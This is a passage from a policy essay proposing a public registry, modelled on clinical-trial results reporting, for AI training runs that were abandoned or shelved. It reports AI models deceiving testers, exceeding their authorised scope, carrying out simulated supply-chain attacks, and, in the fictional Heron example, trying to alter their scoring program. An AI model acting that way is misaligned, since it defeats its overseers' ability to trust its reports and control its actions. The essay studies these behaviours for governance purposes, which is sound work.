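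Judge Naomi Reice Buchwald ruled for the plaintiffs on this point in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Memorandum and Order* (2020). She read the statute's phrase "is approved" to mean that a drug is approved now, whatever its status when the trial ended. The government did not appeal, and the National Institutes of Health changed its guidance on 28 July 2020, according to Ropes & Gray's *NIH Updates ClinicalTrials.gov Guidance to Address Seife v. HHS* (2020). *The Lost Decade* (2021), a commentary on the case, predicted that the ruling would affect hundreds of trials.

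Under the ruling in Seife v. HHS, a company that finished a trial in 2012 still doesn't have to report the results if the FDA never approved the drug. This is a reason not to make the duty to report depend on a product's status. If a registry required outcome reports only for released models, or only for models that the developer admitted to abandoning, companies would argue over which models those were. The Final Rule avoids this problem for newer trials, because sponsors must report results whether they sell the drug, shelve it or transfer it to another company.

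### From a results entry to an outcome report

A results entry consists mainly of tables. The department chose not to require narrative summaries, which Congress had allowed only if they could be written without being misleading or promotional. Each part of a results entry has a rough equivalent for a training run.

| Part of a results entry | What the sponsor enters | Equivalent for a training run |
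|---|---|---|
| Participant flow | How many people started and completed the trial in each group | Compute planned and used; test attempts planned, started and scored |
| Baseline characteristics | Age, sex and other measures at the start | The starting model and its scores before post-training |
| Outcomes | A result for every primary and secondary outcome | A result for every registered test |
| Adverse events | Deaths, serious events and common lesser ones | Security breaches and other misconduct |
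| Protocol and analysis plan | The full documents, with amendments | The evaluation plan, with changes |
| Agreements | Any contract that limits what an outside investigator may publish | Any contract that limits what an outside evaluator may publish |
| Why the study stopped | A brief explanation, if it ended early | The reason for stopping or not releasing |

Participant flow exposes a common way of making a treatment look better than it is. If many patients leave a trial because the drug makes them ill, an average over those who stayed will look too good. The same thing can happen in a model's tests. Suppose a model deceives its testers in 30 of 500 scenarios, or 6 per cent. If the developer discards 100 scenarios as faulty, including 20 in which the model deceived its testers, the reported rate is 10 in 400, or 2.5 per cent. A reader who sees both totals can ask about the missing 100.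 The Code of Federal Regulations requires trial sponsors to explain such gaps.

For each outcome, the sponsor must report the measure, the time point, the number of people analysed and the result in each group, and whether the outcome was primary, secondary, otherwise planned in advance, or added afterwards. The regulation also requires the statistical analyses that the sponsor planned and any others it has already made public. An AI registry could adopt the same rule for public results. If an executive told a newspaper how a model had done on a test, the developer would have to enter the figures.

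Adverse events go into three tables: one for serious events such as a hospital admission, one for less serious events that affected more than 5 per cent of any group, and one for deaths from any cause. Zarin and colleagues explain that the department added the count of deaths because readers could not tell how many people had died. Each row gives the number of people affected and the number at risk.

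Trial sponsors must count an adverse event whether or not they think the treatment caused it. The same rule would be useful for AI, because a developer could otherwise blame a break-in on a badly configured network and leave it out of the report. The report would list every time a model reached an outside system without permission and give the cause separately.

The 5 per cent threshold would not suit AI training runs. A trial may have a few hundred patients, but reinforcement learning can involve millions of attempts at tasks. A model that tampered with its scoring program in 1 per cent of 4 million attempts would do so 40,000 times, and the developer could leave every instance out of the report. A low fixed number of instances would be a better threshold.

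Counts of misconduct also depend on how hard the developer looks. The regulation requires sponsors to declare whether they collected adverse events systematically, for example by asking every patient at every visit, or only noted what patients mentioned unprompted. A developer could likewise report the share of attempts that its monitors read. Twelve incidents would suggest a total of about 120 if the monitors read a tenth of the attempts, but only twelve if they read them all. Without this figure, a company with careful monitoring would look worse than one with hardly any.

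A trial's results entry has no equivalent to a report of what happened to a model's weights. FDA rules separately require sponsors to recover or dispose of unused supplies of a trial drug, but weights are easier to keep and copy than tablets. A developer could keep the weights for research, use them as the starting point for another model, train smaller models on the abandoned model's answers, or let its staff use the model. An outcome report should state which of these the developer has done, because each affects the remaining risk.

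### Reasons for stopping

A sponsor that suspends or terminates a trial, or withdraws it before anyone enrols, must update the trial's status within 30 days and briefly explain why. Ending a trial early does not cancel the duty to report its results.

Williams, Tse and colleagues (2015) examined these explanations in *Terminated Trials in the ClinicalTrials.gov Results Database*. Of the 7,646 trials with posted results in February 2013, 905 (about 12 per cent) had been terminated.

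| Reason for termination | Trials | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Something other than the trial's own data | 619 | 68% |
| The trial's own data, such as evidence of harm or benefit | 193 | 21% |
| No reason given | 93 | 10% |

The most common reason given for stopping, in 350 of the 905 trials, was that too few patients had joined. Primary outcome data were available in the registry for 72 per cent of the trials, but in journals for only 22 per cent. The registry had these data for 91 per cent of the trials that stopped because of their own data, which implies about 66 per cent for the rest. Some of that difference is unavoidable, since a trial that stops after enrolling six patients may have nothing to analyse. The study covered only trials that had posted results, and the others may have stopped for different reasons.

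Many abandoned training runs may reveal little about safety, just as terminated trials often reveal little about the drug. If a run ended because the chips were needed elsewhere, its report could be short, giving the loss up to that point and marking the remaining tests "not done". Nobody knows what share of large runs would qualify for such a short report.

The explanations become more useful when researchers can compare thousands of them. Razuvayevskaya, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Genetic factors associated with reasons for clinical trial stoppage*, trained a program to sort the free-text reasons for 28,561 stopped trials. Trials were more likely to stop for lack of benefit when there was little genetic evidence linking the drug's target to the disease. No single sponsor's explanation would have revealed this pattern, which could help companies choose their next drug. Similar research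 on training runs would need many more entries than frontier developers produce in a year. The registry could collect more by also covering smaller runs.

Sponsors write their own reasons for stopping a trial, and a phrase such as "business decision" can cover almost anything. The commercial reasons for dropping lorcainide, for example, would not have revealed the deaths in its trial. An AI registry could offer a fixed list of reasons, ask the developer to mark all that applied, and publish the test results and registered stopping limits beside the answer. Readers could then see if a company that cited a change of priorities had dropped a model just after it exceeded its registered limit for deception.

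### The case of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is a good test of these ideas because the company explained the decision more fully than developers usually do. Most of the detail comes from an interview that Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, gave to the *Wall Street Journal*. Other outlets mostly repeated that report, so they don't independently confirm it.

Jain told the newspaper that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for telling users what it had done. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, which the *Journal* did not identify. According to Digital Trends, Jain also said it was difficult to let an agent push through obstacles while keeping it within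 its permitted scope.

| Item | What the press accounts contain | What an outcome report would add |
|---|---|---|
| Compute and dates | Planned release in October 2026 | Compute used, and when training began and stopped |
| Evaluations | Worse on two safety evaluations | Their names, the number of attempts, and both models' scores |
| Other tests | Better at completing tasks | All registered tests, including any not done |
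| Incidents | Sometimes used outside tools without asking | How often, and whether this happened only in simulations |
| Reason | Fell short on scope and honest reporting | The limits set beforehand, and when the model passed them |
| Weights | OpenAI will reuse the base model | What happened to the shelved version, and whether staff use it |

The most important omission is the scores, because "didn't quite meet the bar" could describe a rise in deception from 2 to 3 per cent or from 2 to 20, and other developers would respond very differently to each. Rai also reports Jain's remark that OpenAI keeps a particularly high bar for models released to users, but the remark doesn't specify what standard applies to a model that only employees use.

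Outsiders know much more about GPT-6 Astra, which was released, than about its abandoned successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* describes tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models. In simulated cybersecurity tasks, GPT-6 Astra carried out an unsanctioned supply-chain attack, tampering with software that others rely on, in 29.2 per cent of attempts, compared with 6.3 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Along with these figures, the institute disclosed that OpenAI's usual safeguards were off and that the model may have acted differently because it recognised the simulation. A score for GPT-6.1 Astra on the same tasks would show whether it was worse, and by how much. The article also calls both models simply "Astra", so a reader might attribute the 29.2 per cent to the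 shelved one. A registration number for each model would prevent that confusion.

It is unclear whether OpenAI has abandoned GPT-6.1 Astra. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that the company will use the same base model for future generations of GPT-6 and apply reinforcement learning that rewards the correct behaviour. If OpenAI restarts post-training from the base model, it will have abandoned GPT-6.1 Astra but not the model underneath it. If it continues training the shelved version, that version becomes a checkpoint on the way to a later release, and OpenAI could argue that it never abandoned anything.

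A separate entry for each post-training branch would settle most of this. The base model's entry would stay open, and the branch's entry would need an outcome report because the company had prepared that version for release and then decided against it. If a new model were later trained from the shelved weights, its entry would link to the report, so that anyone assessing the new model could check whether the further training had removed the fault or only made it rarer on the tests that first revealed it.

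### Indefinite pauses and slow deadlines

Any rule that sets the reporting deadline by when a run ends gives developers a reason not to end it. ClinicalTrials.gov has the same problem. A sponsor enters its own estimate of the primary completion date and may leave an abandoned trial marked as ongoing. The registry changes the status to "unknown" if the expected completion date has passed and nobody has verified the record for two years. This warns readers but doesn't make the sponsor report results.

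A developer can also pause a run and intend to resume it. In September 2026 OpenAI suspended training of its most capable models until it was confident of better safeguards, according to a *Washington Post* report cited by Eastern Eye. The company gave no date for resuming. A registry would have to treat such a run fairly without letting the developer list it as paused indefinitely.

The registry could count from the last update to the weights, which a developer's computer logs record automatically. If 90 days passed without another update, the registry would treat the run as stopped and the report would become due. A developer that later resumed could reopen the entry and file a second report when the run ended. To prevent a company from restarting the count with a brief training job, the rule could ignore any job that used less than, say, 1 per cent of the run's planned compute. Ninety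 days is a guess, but would be long enough for most repairs and short reviews.

Medicine's one-year deadline is too long for AI. Drug development takes years, so a company planning its next trial can usually wait for a competitor's results. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and planned to release its successor the following month. A run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP takes 69 days on 100,000 chips, so a developer could complete five in sequence within a year, all with a training method that another company had already found to be faulty.

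There is also less reason for the delay. A trial's sponsor has to collect and check records from many hospitals before its statisticians can begin, but a developer already has the test scores on its computers when it decides to drop a model. It could report the status and reason within 30 days, as trial sponsors do, and file the tables 90 days after the last weight update. An investigation into the cause might take longer. Trial sponsors may submit secondary outcomes after the main results if those data take longer to collect, and a developer could add its findings in the same way.

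Some delays would still be justified, for instance if a report described a weakness that attackers could exploit before the developer had fixed it in its other models. The registry could allow one delay of 90 days, which would end early if the developer released any model derived from the shelved one. Otherwise, customers could be using the new model before anyone outside the company had learned what was wrong with the shelved one.

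### A sample outcome report

The report below is for Heron, the fictional model that Larkmoor AI registered as TR-2027-0041. Larkmoor stopped post-training on 12 July 2027, so the report was due on 10 October. The company filed it on 4 October.

| Item | Registered plan | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Post-training ends 15 July 2027, then public release | Stopped 12 July 2027; no release |
| Pretraining compute | 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
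| Post-training compute | 1 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 9.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Final pretraining loss | 1.77, between 1.75 and 1.79 | 1.78 |
| Programming tasks, one attempt each | 60 to 70 per cent solved | 74 per cent |
| Mathematics and science | Three tests, one replaced on 20 June | 81, 77 and 69 per cent; 90 per cent on the replaced test, whose questions were in the training data |
| Deception, 500 scenarios | Stop above 5 per cent at two successive checkpoints; limit raised to 8 per cent on 2 July | 3, 4, 6, 9 and 10 per cent at weekly checkpoints from 14 June to 12 July; 3 per cent for Larkmoor's previous model |
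| Exceeding permissions | 1,000 tasks, held back until the end | 71 violations in 962 scored tasks (7.4 per cent); a software fault spoiled the other 38 |
| Cyberattack evaluation | By an outside body | Completed 20 August; the evaluator's report is attached, and its contract allows publication |
| Biology evaluation | By an outside body | Not done; Larkmoor cancelled it after stopping the run |
| Serious incidents | Isolated machines, no outside network | None; network logs cover the whole run |
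| Other incidents | – | 38 attempts to alter the scoring program, found by monitors that read a quarter of 4 million attempts |
| Reason for stopping | Registered limits | Safety result: deception above 8 per cent on 5 and 12 July |
| Weights | – | Base model kept for a new branch; Heron's checkpoints kept offline for investigation, with no other staff use |

Heron's loss was within the forecast range and its programming score was better than forecast, so it did not fail for technical reasons. The original deception limit would have stopped the run on 5 July, after scores of 6 and 9 per cent. Because Larkmoor raised the limit, training continued for another week and used about 1.6 × 10²⁵ more FLOP.

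The company had some excuse on 2 July, when it had seen only the 6 per cent score. A model with a true deception rate of exactly 5 per cent would still score 6 per cent or higher on 500 scenarios about 18 per cent of the time. But the two-checkpoint rule already allowed for one unlucky score, so raising the limit as well made a second allowance for chance.

The incomplete tests also limit what a reader can conclude. Heron's rate of exceeding permissions could be between 7.1 and 10.9 per cent, depending on how it would have done on the 38 spoiled tasks. Monitors read only a quarter of the training attempts and found 38 in which Heron tried to alter the scoring program, which suggests about 150 in all. Nobody tested Heron's knowledge of biological weapons, but an evaluator still could, because Larkmoor has kept the checkpoints.

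## Deciding who may see the record

The record for Heron, Larkmoor's fictional model, lists its size, the date the company expected to finish it and how often it deceived its testers. Rival developers would like to know the size and the date, while other people may have a better claim to know about the deception. ClinicalTrials.gov publishes most of what sponsors file, but the main proposals for an AI registry would show the record only to governments. A registry could also show governments the full record and publish only a summary, or publish the full record after a delay.

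### Reasons for publishing and for secrecy

The argument for a public registry has three premises:

1. People outside the government make choices that depend on how training runs turned out.
2. What a regulator learns does not reach those people by itself.
3. Outsiders need to be able to check both the developers and the regulator.

The FDA knew about the unpublished antidepressant trials, but this did little for doctors, which supports the claim about regulators. Research on outcome switching supports the need for outside checks, because Goldacre's and Holst's teams found the switches by reading public entries. The claim about outsiders' choices is easier to dispute, because the people who need an abandoned model's results are mostly other developers, researchers and lawmakers, and a government could share them privately with some of these people.

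Supporters of a confidential registry want to give governments information they lack. Hadfield wants officials to see what companies are building so that they can decide which rules it needs, an aim she calls "legibility to the state". Tax authorities see companies' accounts without publishing them, and she thinks an AI registry could work the same way. Other laws could require companies to inform the public. McKernon and colleagues add that publishing the record could help rivals and criminals, and that a confidential registry would be quicker to set up because it would meet less resistance from developers and raise fewer legal questions.

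These reasons justify withholding some fields, but not all of them. The prediction that developers would resist a public registry is probably right, though they would resist partly to hide bad results. Fagan observes in *The Governance of Clinical Trial Data* that drug companies may prefer secrecy when a result disappoints the market or weakens them against competitors. A registry exists to override that preference, so it should keep a developer's methods confidential but not hide results to protect the developer's reputation.

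A confidential registry would still let a regulator ask Larkmoor why it raised Heron's deception limit in the middle of training. The regulator could also notice that several companies' bad models came from the same training method and warn other companies. Hadfield suggests that if one developer reported a dangerous ability that its rivals had not tested for, the government could suspend the registration of the rivals' models while it investigated. Officials could also calculate how often large runs go wrong.

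The public would learn none of this unless the regulator published totals, and when there are few companies, totals can reveal what each one did. If only two companies trained models above the threshold and the regulator announced that developers had shelved three for deception, each company could subtract its own and learn the other's number. McKernon and colleagues would let the public check only whether a particular model is registered. This would help a customer about to use a model but would not reveal how an abandoned one behaved. Hadfield and colleagues leave room for more disclosure. They contrast their confidential registry with the public database in a 2023 draft of the EU's AI Act, but would let governments share information other than trade secrets with the public.

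### How trial rules protect commercial information

Public trial registries already keep a good deal private, mainly by not collecting it. An entry on ClinicalTrials.gov names the drug, sometimes only by a company code, and gives the dose, the disease and the outcomes. The company does not have to disclose how it makes the drug, and the results contain no individual patients' records.

The sponsor may black out trade secrets, confidential commercial information and personal details in the protocol and the analysis plan, but not information that the regulation requires elsewhere in the entry, such as the primary outcome. The delays allowed for products still in development also protect companies.

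When a trial tests a medical device that the FDA has never approved or cleared, the American registry keeps the trial's registration sealed until the agency does so, unless the sponsor agrees to earlier publication. For trials under the 2017 rule, the results still become public, and the sponsor must then supply enough description for readers to understand them. A training-run registry could follow this precedent by accepting a confidential entry at the start and publishing an account of the run when the outcome report is due.

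The European Union tried a more flexible system. When its Clinical Trials Information System opened in January 2022, sponsors could ask to defer publication of particular data and documents, in some cases until seven years after the trial ended. In June 2024 the European Medicines Agency, which runs the system, abolished these deferrals. It now publishes a shorter list of documents, generally sooner, and sponsors black out confidential passages. Seven years would be far too long for AI. A small regulator would also find it easier to apply one list of public fields to every developer than to judge each request.

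The EU's chemicals law, REACH, sets public access field by field. According to McKernon and colleagues, the public can see a chemical's classification and labelling, but its full composition and manufacturing process stay confidential. Fagan proposes setting access to trial data by type of user. Everyone could read trial summaries free of charge, and heavy users such as insurers and AI developers would pay for standardised data in bulk. An AI registry could also vary access by user, but without charging a fee. It could let approved researchers see fields that are closed to the public, on condition that they published only their findings.

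### Sensitive details in a training run's record

A developer's trade secrets include the design of its model, its training data and the compute it used. A registry could leave out the design and the data, as trial registries leave out manufacturing details, because readers can learn that Heron deceived its testers in 10 per cent of scenarios without knowing either. Compute is harder to leave out, because readers need it to judge what a failed run cost and which runs are comparable.

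Withholding one figure may not keep it secret. As a rule of thumb, pretraining compute in FLOP is six times the number of weights times the number of tokens, so anyone who knows the compute and the number of tokens can estimate the number of weights. Heron's 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and 25 trillion tokens give 3 × 10²⁶ ÷ (6 × 2.5 × 10¹³), or 2 trillion weights. The registry could publish compute as a range, such as 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP, and withhold the numbers of tokens and weights.

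McKernon and colleagues also warn that test results could show malicious people how to misuse a model or get round its safeguards. How much they could learn depends on how detailed the results are. Britain's AI Security Institute published the rate at which GPT-6 Astra carried out simulated supply-chain attacks, but an attacker could not learn a method from that rate. A transcript of a successful attack could reveal one, as could a description of the training data that taught a model to design a pathogen. Thieves might also try to steal the model itself, so only the regulator should be told where Larkmoor stores Heron's checkpoints and who can open them.

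Withholding a result can itself reveal something. In a short note, *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments*, Aaron Scher writes that if the registry left out hazardous work, a novice could find the dangerous topics by looking for obvious gaps. A researcher who registered an experiment and then published nothing might also reveal too much. Scher suspected that this argument went too far, since it implies that any clear picture of a research field is harmful. He doubted that the database was worth building, but mainly because of its cost and the difficulty of getting researchers to take part.

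Selectively withholding results from a registry of training runs can reveal which models are dangerous. Suppose biology tests find a dangerous ability in 5 of 100 models. If developers withhold only those five scores, every blank identifies a dangerous model, whereas if the registry withholds all 100, a blank means only a 5 per cent chance that the model has the ability. The registry should therefore decide in advance which fields are secret and withhold them for harmless models too. It must still disclose when a run ended without a release, because its purpose is to reveal this.

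A run's plans also show rivals how fast a developer is moving. From Heron's two filings, a competitor could have learned by late May 2027 that Larkmoor expected to finish post-training in mid-July, and could have hurried its own model out first. McKernon and colleagues fear that such information would encourage developers to weaken safety measures in a race. Drug companies already face this kind of exposure. Krieger (2021), in *Trials and Terminations*, explains that they learn of rivals' projects from patent filings, scientific papers, company documents and trial registries. However, patents protect their drugs, and their trials take years, so early notice harms them less than it would harm an AI developer with a lead of a few months.

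The registry could hide the plans until the run ended and still prove that the developer had filed them beforehand. On the day of filing, it would publish a digital fingerprint of each field, a short string of characters that a standard program computes from the text. Nobody can feasibly recover the text from the string, and changing one word produces a different string. The program would mix in random characters so that rivals couldn't test guesses. When the registry later published Heron's original 5 per cent deception limit, anyone could check that it matched the fingerprint from May, even if other fields stayed secret.

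### What companies do when a rival's project fails

Krieger studied how drug companies react to each other's failures, following 10,639 phase 2 projects between 1997 and 2014, each consisting of one drug for one disease. He compared projects whose rivals had announced a failure in the previous two quarters with projects of the same age, for the same kind of disease, whose rivals had not. On average, companies ended 1.2 per cent of projects each quarter.

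| The rival's failed drug | Change in the rate at which companies ended their own projects |
|---|---|
| Same disease, same biological mechanism | More than doubled |
| Different disease, same mechanism | Up 18 per cent |
| Same disease, different mechanism | No measurable change |

Companies treated the failure of a similar drug as a warning about their own. In 2018, for example, Incyte announced that epacodastat, a cancer drug that blocks an enzyme called IDO, had failed. NewLink Genetics then stopped a melanoma trial of its own IDO drug and cited a competitor's failure, and Bristol-Myers closed three trials of another IDO drug. If companies had cared mainly about competition, the failure of a rival drug for the same disease should have encouraged them to continue.

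Krieger estimates that learning from rivals redirected more than $2 billion of research spending. Two similar drugs that share a flaw might also fail independently, which would look like learning. He found no rise in terminations in the three quarters before the rival's announcement, which makes that explanation less likely but doesn't exclude it. His results also suggest that rivals react to brief news, since many of the announcements gave little detail and companies did not have to publish their findings.

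*Information Disclosure and Peer Innovation* (Hsu, Lee and colleagues, 2024) examines whether the 2007 law increased this kind of learning. The study followed 6,537 company drug projects from 2002 to 2012 and counted a project as suspended if the company announced the suspension or gave no update for several years. After the law, the yearly chance of suspension rose by 4.7 percentage points, allowing for differences between projects and companies, compared with an average of 11 per cent over the whole period.

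The financial crisis began at about the same time, so the team also compared diseases. Academics had been registering trials since the journal editors' policy took effect, and the team therefore expected the law to add less information about diseases that academics studied heavily. Suspensions rose more where companies ran most of the trials. The rise would be about 2.7 percentage points larger for a disease with only company trials than for one with only academic trials. Companies also started fewer new projects in the diseases where they ran most of the trials.

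Hsu and colleagues attribute the change to detailed results from rivals' failures, but most failed drugs were exempt from results reporting until 2017. Companies may have learned from results that others posted voluntarily, or from the wider registration of trials, so the study can't show that a duty to report failures caused the rise.

The 2017 rule, which ended that exemption, is a better test. In the working paper *Disclosure and the Pace of Drug Development*, Cunningham, Ederer and colleagues compared company trials before and after the rule.

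| Measure | Before the rule | After the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Unsuccessful phase 2 trials with results reported within two years | 60% | 75% |
| Typical length of a phase 2 trial | About 700 days | About 900 days |
| Phase 1 trials followed by another trial of the drug within a year | Almost 70% | Under 50% |
| Hospitals and clinics taking part in a phase 2 cancer trial after two years | About 8 | Under 4 |

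The team thinks companies slowed their trials to see rivals' results first. Trials run by universities and other non-commercial sponsors also reported far more results after the rule, but they slowed little or not at all, as one would expect if competition caused the delay. Company trials also took longer to finish when more trials of similar drugs had ended but not yet reported, but only after the rule. Some of the slowdown began in 2015 and 2016, after the government had announced the rule, so a separate trend may have contributed. The pandemic can't explain all of the slowdown, because trials that began in 2017 were already less likely to finish within two years.

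A simplified version of the team's model shows why waiting can be more profitable. Suppose two AI developers are considering the same new training method. A run costs $200 million and has a 30 per cent chance of producing an AI model worth $1 billion, so starting now has an expected value of 0.3 × $1 billion − $200 million, or $100 million. There is an 80 per cent chance that both companies will get the same result, and otherwise their results are independent.

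If one company waits and sees the other succeed, its own chance rises to 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 86 per cent, and a run is worth $660 million. If it sees a failure, its chance falls to 6 per cent and it doesn't start. Waiting is therefore worth 0.3 × $660 million, or $198 million, before any loss from delay. Without disclosure, the company would gain nothing by waiting. If customers moved to the faster company and the delay halved the value of waiting to $99 million, both companies would start at once. Because AI developers lose more by being late than drug companies do, publication might slow them less.

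Another reason to delay publishing a run's plans is that rivals might copy a method before anyone knows whether it works. Cambridge Judge Business School describes a study of more than 9,000 projects at the 15 largest drug companies over 17 years. Learning about a rival's projects before they had completed phase 2 made a company more likely to start a similar one, but these projects were no more likely to win approval.

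### When avoiding a dead end is unwelcome

In medicine, learning from a rival's failure spares patients a drug that probably won't help them and frees money for better ones. But Hsu and colleagues estimate that the slower growth in new projects deprived patients of health gains worth 7.6 million years of healthy life, although they also found that serious side effects became less frequent. These estimates are rough because they come from comparing groups of diseases that may differ in other ways.

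AI developers would also save money and make faster progress, but that speed is a drawback for people who want AI development to slow down so that safety research and regulation can catch up. In the example of the two developers, disclosure cuts the expected number of runs from 2 to 1.3, because the second company starts only if the first succeeds. The chips this frees up go to other work. If four companies each avoided a failed 69-day run on 100,000 chips, they would have 276 days on a cluster of that size for something more promising.

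Sharing records could still either speed up or slow down AI development. Companies that wait for each other's results start later, and a company that reads about a rival's failed run may abandon a whole line of research. Nobody has measured which effect would be larger in AI. A government that wants to slow development would do better to restrict training directly than to rely on developers' ignorance of each other's mistakes. That ignorance wastes electricity and chips, and it can leave several companies to discover the same dangerous behaviour separately.

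The registry could also treat safety failures differently from technical ones. Every developer should learn quickly that a training method made a model deceptive, even if the warning helps some of them build a working product sooner. Learning that a method failed to improve a model's loss is less urgent. Krieger's results suggest that the training method is the most important field to publish, because companies reacted strongly only when the failed drug worked in the same way as their own. Readers who know that Larkmoor dropped a model, but not how it trained the model, can't tell which of their own projects to stop. The registry could therefore publish the method promptly when a run exceeded a registered safety limit, and hold it back for two years otherwise. Readers could infer from a missing method that the run had probably failed for another reason, but they wouldn't learn what to avoid.

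### Access to Heron's record

Larkmoor stopped Heron for a safety reason, so under these rules the public would see Heron's method along with the outcome report, which the company filed on 4 October 2027.

| Part of the record | Public at once | Public with the outcome report | Regulator only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Developer, project number and fingerprints | Both filings and their dates | – |
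| Timetable | – | Planned and actual dates | – |
| Compute | – | 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP | Exact compute, weights and tokens |
| Method | – | Reinforcement learning on programming tasks and human preferences | Data sources and details of the scoring |
| Pretraining loss | – | – (after two years) | Forecast and result until then |
| Deception and permissions tests | – | Limits, changes to them and all scores | The test questions |
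| Cyberattack evaluation | – | Overall score | Methods of attack |
| Biology evaluation | – | Whether anyone did it | Any score, for every model |
| Incidents | Any that affected outsiders | The 38 attempts to alter the scoring program | How Heron made them |
| Status | Stopped, within 30 days | Reason for stopping | – |
| Weights | – | Whether Larkmoor kept or reused them | Location and access list |

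The public would wait more than seven months after the first filing to see most of the record. By then Heron's timetable would be of little use to a rival, but another developer planning a similar run could still use the deception scores. The regulator would have had the plans since February and could have questioned the higher deception limit in July, while Larkmoor was still training the model.

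## Catching unregistered runs and missing reports

Larkmoor's record for Heron exists only because the company filed it. A developer that wanted to hide a failed model could leave the run out of the registry, or register it and never send the outcome report. Missing reports are easier to catch than unregistered runs, because anyone can see when a registered run has passed its reporting deadline. American regulators have had years to pursue missing clinical trial reports but have pursued few.

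### How the FDA has enforced the duty to report

According to the FDA (2026), 29.6 per cent of the studies that are highly likely to be covered by the law have no results on ClinicalTrials.gov. On 30 March 2026 the agency wrote to more than 2,200 companies and researchers responsible for more than 3,000 trials, asking them to comply voluntarily. Some may already have submitted results that had not passed the National Library of Medicine's quality check.

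Formal enforcement starts with a preliminary notice from the FDA, which describes the suspected violation and gives the sponsor 30 days to correct it. The FDA then reviews the trial again and can issue a Notice of Noncompliance, its official finding that the sponsor broke the law. If the sponsor does not correct the violation within another 30 days, the FDA can seek a fine.

| Action | Total | Date of count |
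|---|---|---|
| Preliminary notices since 2013 | 232 | 24 April 2026 |
| Formal notices since April 2021 | 8 | July 2026 |
| Further formal notices | 2 | October 2026 |
| Fines | None reported | November 2026 |

The count of preliminary notices comes from *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t* (Wicks and Clissold, 2026), a commentary posted on a blog about FDA law. The eight formal notices come from the table on the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* enforcement page, which lists no fine for any of them. *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs* (Russo, 2026) reports that the latest letters went to Duchesnay and Addex in October. That makes ten formal notices, if the agency sent no others after July.

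Each step takes a long time. FDA's *Pre-Notices for Potential Noncompliance* gives the dates of the preliminary notices. For the seven sponsors whose formal notices have dates, the formal notice came between nine months and just over two years after the preliminary one. Duchesnay's came sooner. In a preliminary notice signed on 17 March 2026, the FDA told the company that results were missing for a trial of a drug for nausea in pregnant adolescents. Duchesnay had entered some results in June 2022 but never completed the submission. The formal notice came about seven months after the preliminary one, and more than four years after the company's last known work on the entry.

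Outside researchers have monitored compliance more closely than the agency has. In *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.Gov* (2020), DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre of Oxford examined trials whose results fell due once the Final Rule was in force. According to HealthExec, sponsors reported 41 per cent of the trials within the one-year limit, and 1,523 trials had no results by 16 September 2019. The median time to report was 424 days, 59 more than the law allows. Including late reports, the share was 64 per cent, according to InSight+. The team found no improvement since July 2018 and thought weak enforcement was the likely reason.

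The same group runs a public tracker, the Bennett Institute's *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, which lists overdue trials, ranks sponsors and adds up the fines the government could have imposed. It exists because the FDA does not publish such a list. By May 2026 the tracker showed 21.5 per cent of results missing, according to TranspariMED's *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities* (2026). The figure was 36 per cent in 2019, but a report that arrives years late lowers it as much as one that arrives on time.

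TranspariMED, which campaigns for trial reporting, attributes the gap between the tracker's figure of 21.5 per cent and the FDA's 29.6 per cent to the difficulty of telling which trials the law covers, which also slows enforcement. A registry of training runs could avoid this problem by deciding whether a run is covered when the developer files. The entry would show when the outcome report was due, or state that none was required, so a program could list overdue reports without anyone having to investigate.

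### Do warnings work?

The FDA said in December 2023 that it had sent more than 100 preliminary notices, and that more than 90 per cent of them had led sponsors to fix the problem. All five sponsors that had received a formal notice had also resolved their cases. According to CenterWatch, independent researchers reported a similar rate in *JAMA* after using freedom-of-information requests to obtain 58 preliminary notices sent between 2013 and April 2021. About 90 per cent of the recipients supplied the missing information, and half of those who sent missing results did so within about three weeks.

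Neither figure comes from an experiment. The FDA chose whom to write to, and some of those sponsors might have reported anyway. But many of them were years late and then responded within weeks, which is hard to attribute to coincidence. The main problem is that the FDA sends few letters. It had sent just over 100 by December 2023 and 232 by April 2026, or roughly 55 a year over that period. At that rate, it would need about 50 years to send a notice for each of the 3,000 trials in its March mailing.

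Reminders may also help. Sensible Medicine's *The FDA has an invisible clinical trials problem* recounts that Europe's drug regulator emailed investigators whose results were missing, though it had no power to compel them, and that reporting rose substantially. Reminders from campaigners seem to have less effect. *FDAAA 801 Compliance Outreach and Impact Analysis* (2026), by the student-led group Universities Allied for Essential Medicines, reports that the group pressed 39 sponsors with poor records. The sponsors' compliance rose by an average of 2.17 per cent in about three months, and at some institutions it fell.

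Reminders can help when a sponsor has forgotten to report, but they will do less when it knows the law and has decided not to. Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, accused companies of suppressing bad results. Wicks and Clissold think that may be true of a few, but in their experience most failures to report come from missed deadlines, staff turnover and confusion over who is responsible, or from sponsors that no longer exist.

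In *FDA Focuses on Closing the Clinical Trial Reporting Gap for Research Integrity*, Tidmarsh says large drug companies generally report better than university hospitals because they have departments that handle reporting. Frontier developers are more like the drug companies, since a company that can reserve 100,000 chips can also track its reporting deadlines. If its outcome report were missing, a regulator would have more reason to suspect that the company chose not to file it than that it forgot, and would need to do more than send a reminder.

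### What a fine would cost

The statute allows a fine of up to $10,000 for all the violations in one proceeding, plus up to $10,000 for each day that a violation continues. The government raises these amounts with inflation. *Evaluating the current landscape of clinical trials registration and results reporting policies*, a 2025 survey of American academic centres, gives the daily maximum as $14,724, which comes to about $5.4 million over a year.

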